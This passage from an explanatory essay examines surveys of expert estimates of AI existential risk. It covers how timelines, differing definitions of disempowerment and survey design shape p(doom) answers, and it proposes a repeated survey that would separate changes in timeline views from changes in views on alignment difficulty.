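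The small figure is less surprising given that nobody's 50% date was later than 2045, so nearly all of them presumably thought AGI very likely before 2100. Their dates could then affect their answers mainly by changing the time left to prepare, rather than the chance that AGI would arrive. That effect seems to have been small compared with their other disagreements, such as those over alignment, politics and what counts as disempowerment. The organisers did not ask how hard people thought alignment was, so nobody can say how much of the other 94% those views would account for.

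Respondents interpreted the risk question differently. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which might not even make the future bad. Others counted disempowerment only if few human values survived. Critics of the survey also said that the organisers had invited people from one part of the field and given them memos arguing for particular priorities. An organiser agreed that the memos had some effect on the answers but thought it was small, since many attendees had probably answered before reading them.

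AI researchers in general are less worried than this group, perhaps partly because they have read less about AI safety. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts least familiar with AI safety ideas were also the least concerned. If reading about safety makes people more worried, researchers' p(doom) can rise even if they have seen no new evidence about timelines or the difficulty of alignment. But people who are already worried may also be more likely to read about safety.

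Repeat surveys of the same people can better separate these explanations. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts and superforecasters rated how much AI would affect society by 2040 on a scale from 1 to 10, then did so again nine months later. The averages changed little, with the experts' rising by only 0.2, but 15% of participants raised their rating by more than a point and 11% lowered theirs by more than a point. AI Impacts surveyed different people each time, so it could not have detected these individual changes.

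The median expert on this panel gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, 17 years later than the safety leaders' median, though the definitions differ. The panel may have underestimated near-term progress. Its experts predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey had closed. The institute's summary mentions no question about the difficulty of alignment.

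### Whether anyone has counted conflation

Nobody seems to have published a count of how often public statements about AI risk leave unclear whether the speaker has changed their mind about when AGI will arrive or about how hard it will be to control. The closest work is *Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD on debates about AI risk on Lex Fridman's podcast. It divides the arguments of "doomers" and "boomers" into definitional, factual, causal and moral premises. A similar method could separate claims about when AGI will arrive from claims about why it would be hard to control. But the paper compares two camps, and such a count would require tracking changes in each person's view.

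*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists missing timeframes and differing definitions of doom among the reasons published estimates are hard to compare. To find out how common the problem is, someone would have to collect every statement of a changed p(doom) from a fixed set of outlets and have two people sort them independently. The LessWrong answers suggest the sorters would often disagree, since at least one of the six could go under two headings, even though all six were short and replied to a question about exactly this subject.

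It would be easier to ask researchers directly, using a survey that asks the same people each year for an arrival date, how much work alignment still needs, and the reason for any change. AI Impacts already has most of what it would need to run one. In July 2025, Katja Grace replied to AlexChalk's *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025) that the results of the group's 2024 survey "should be out soon".
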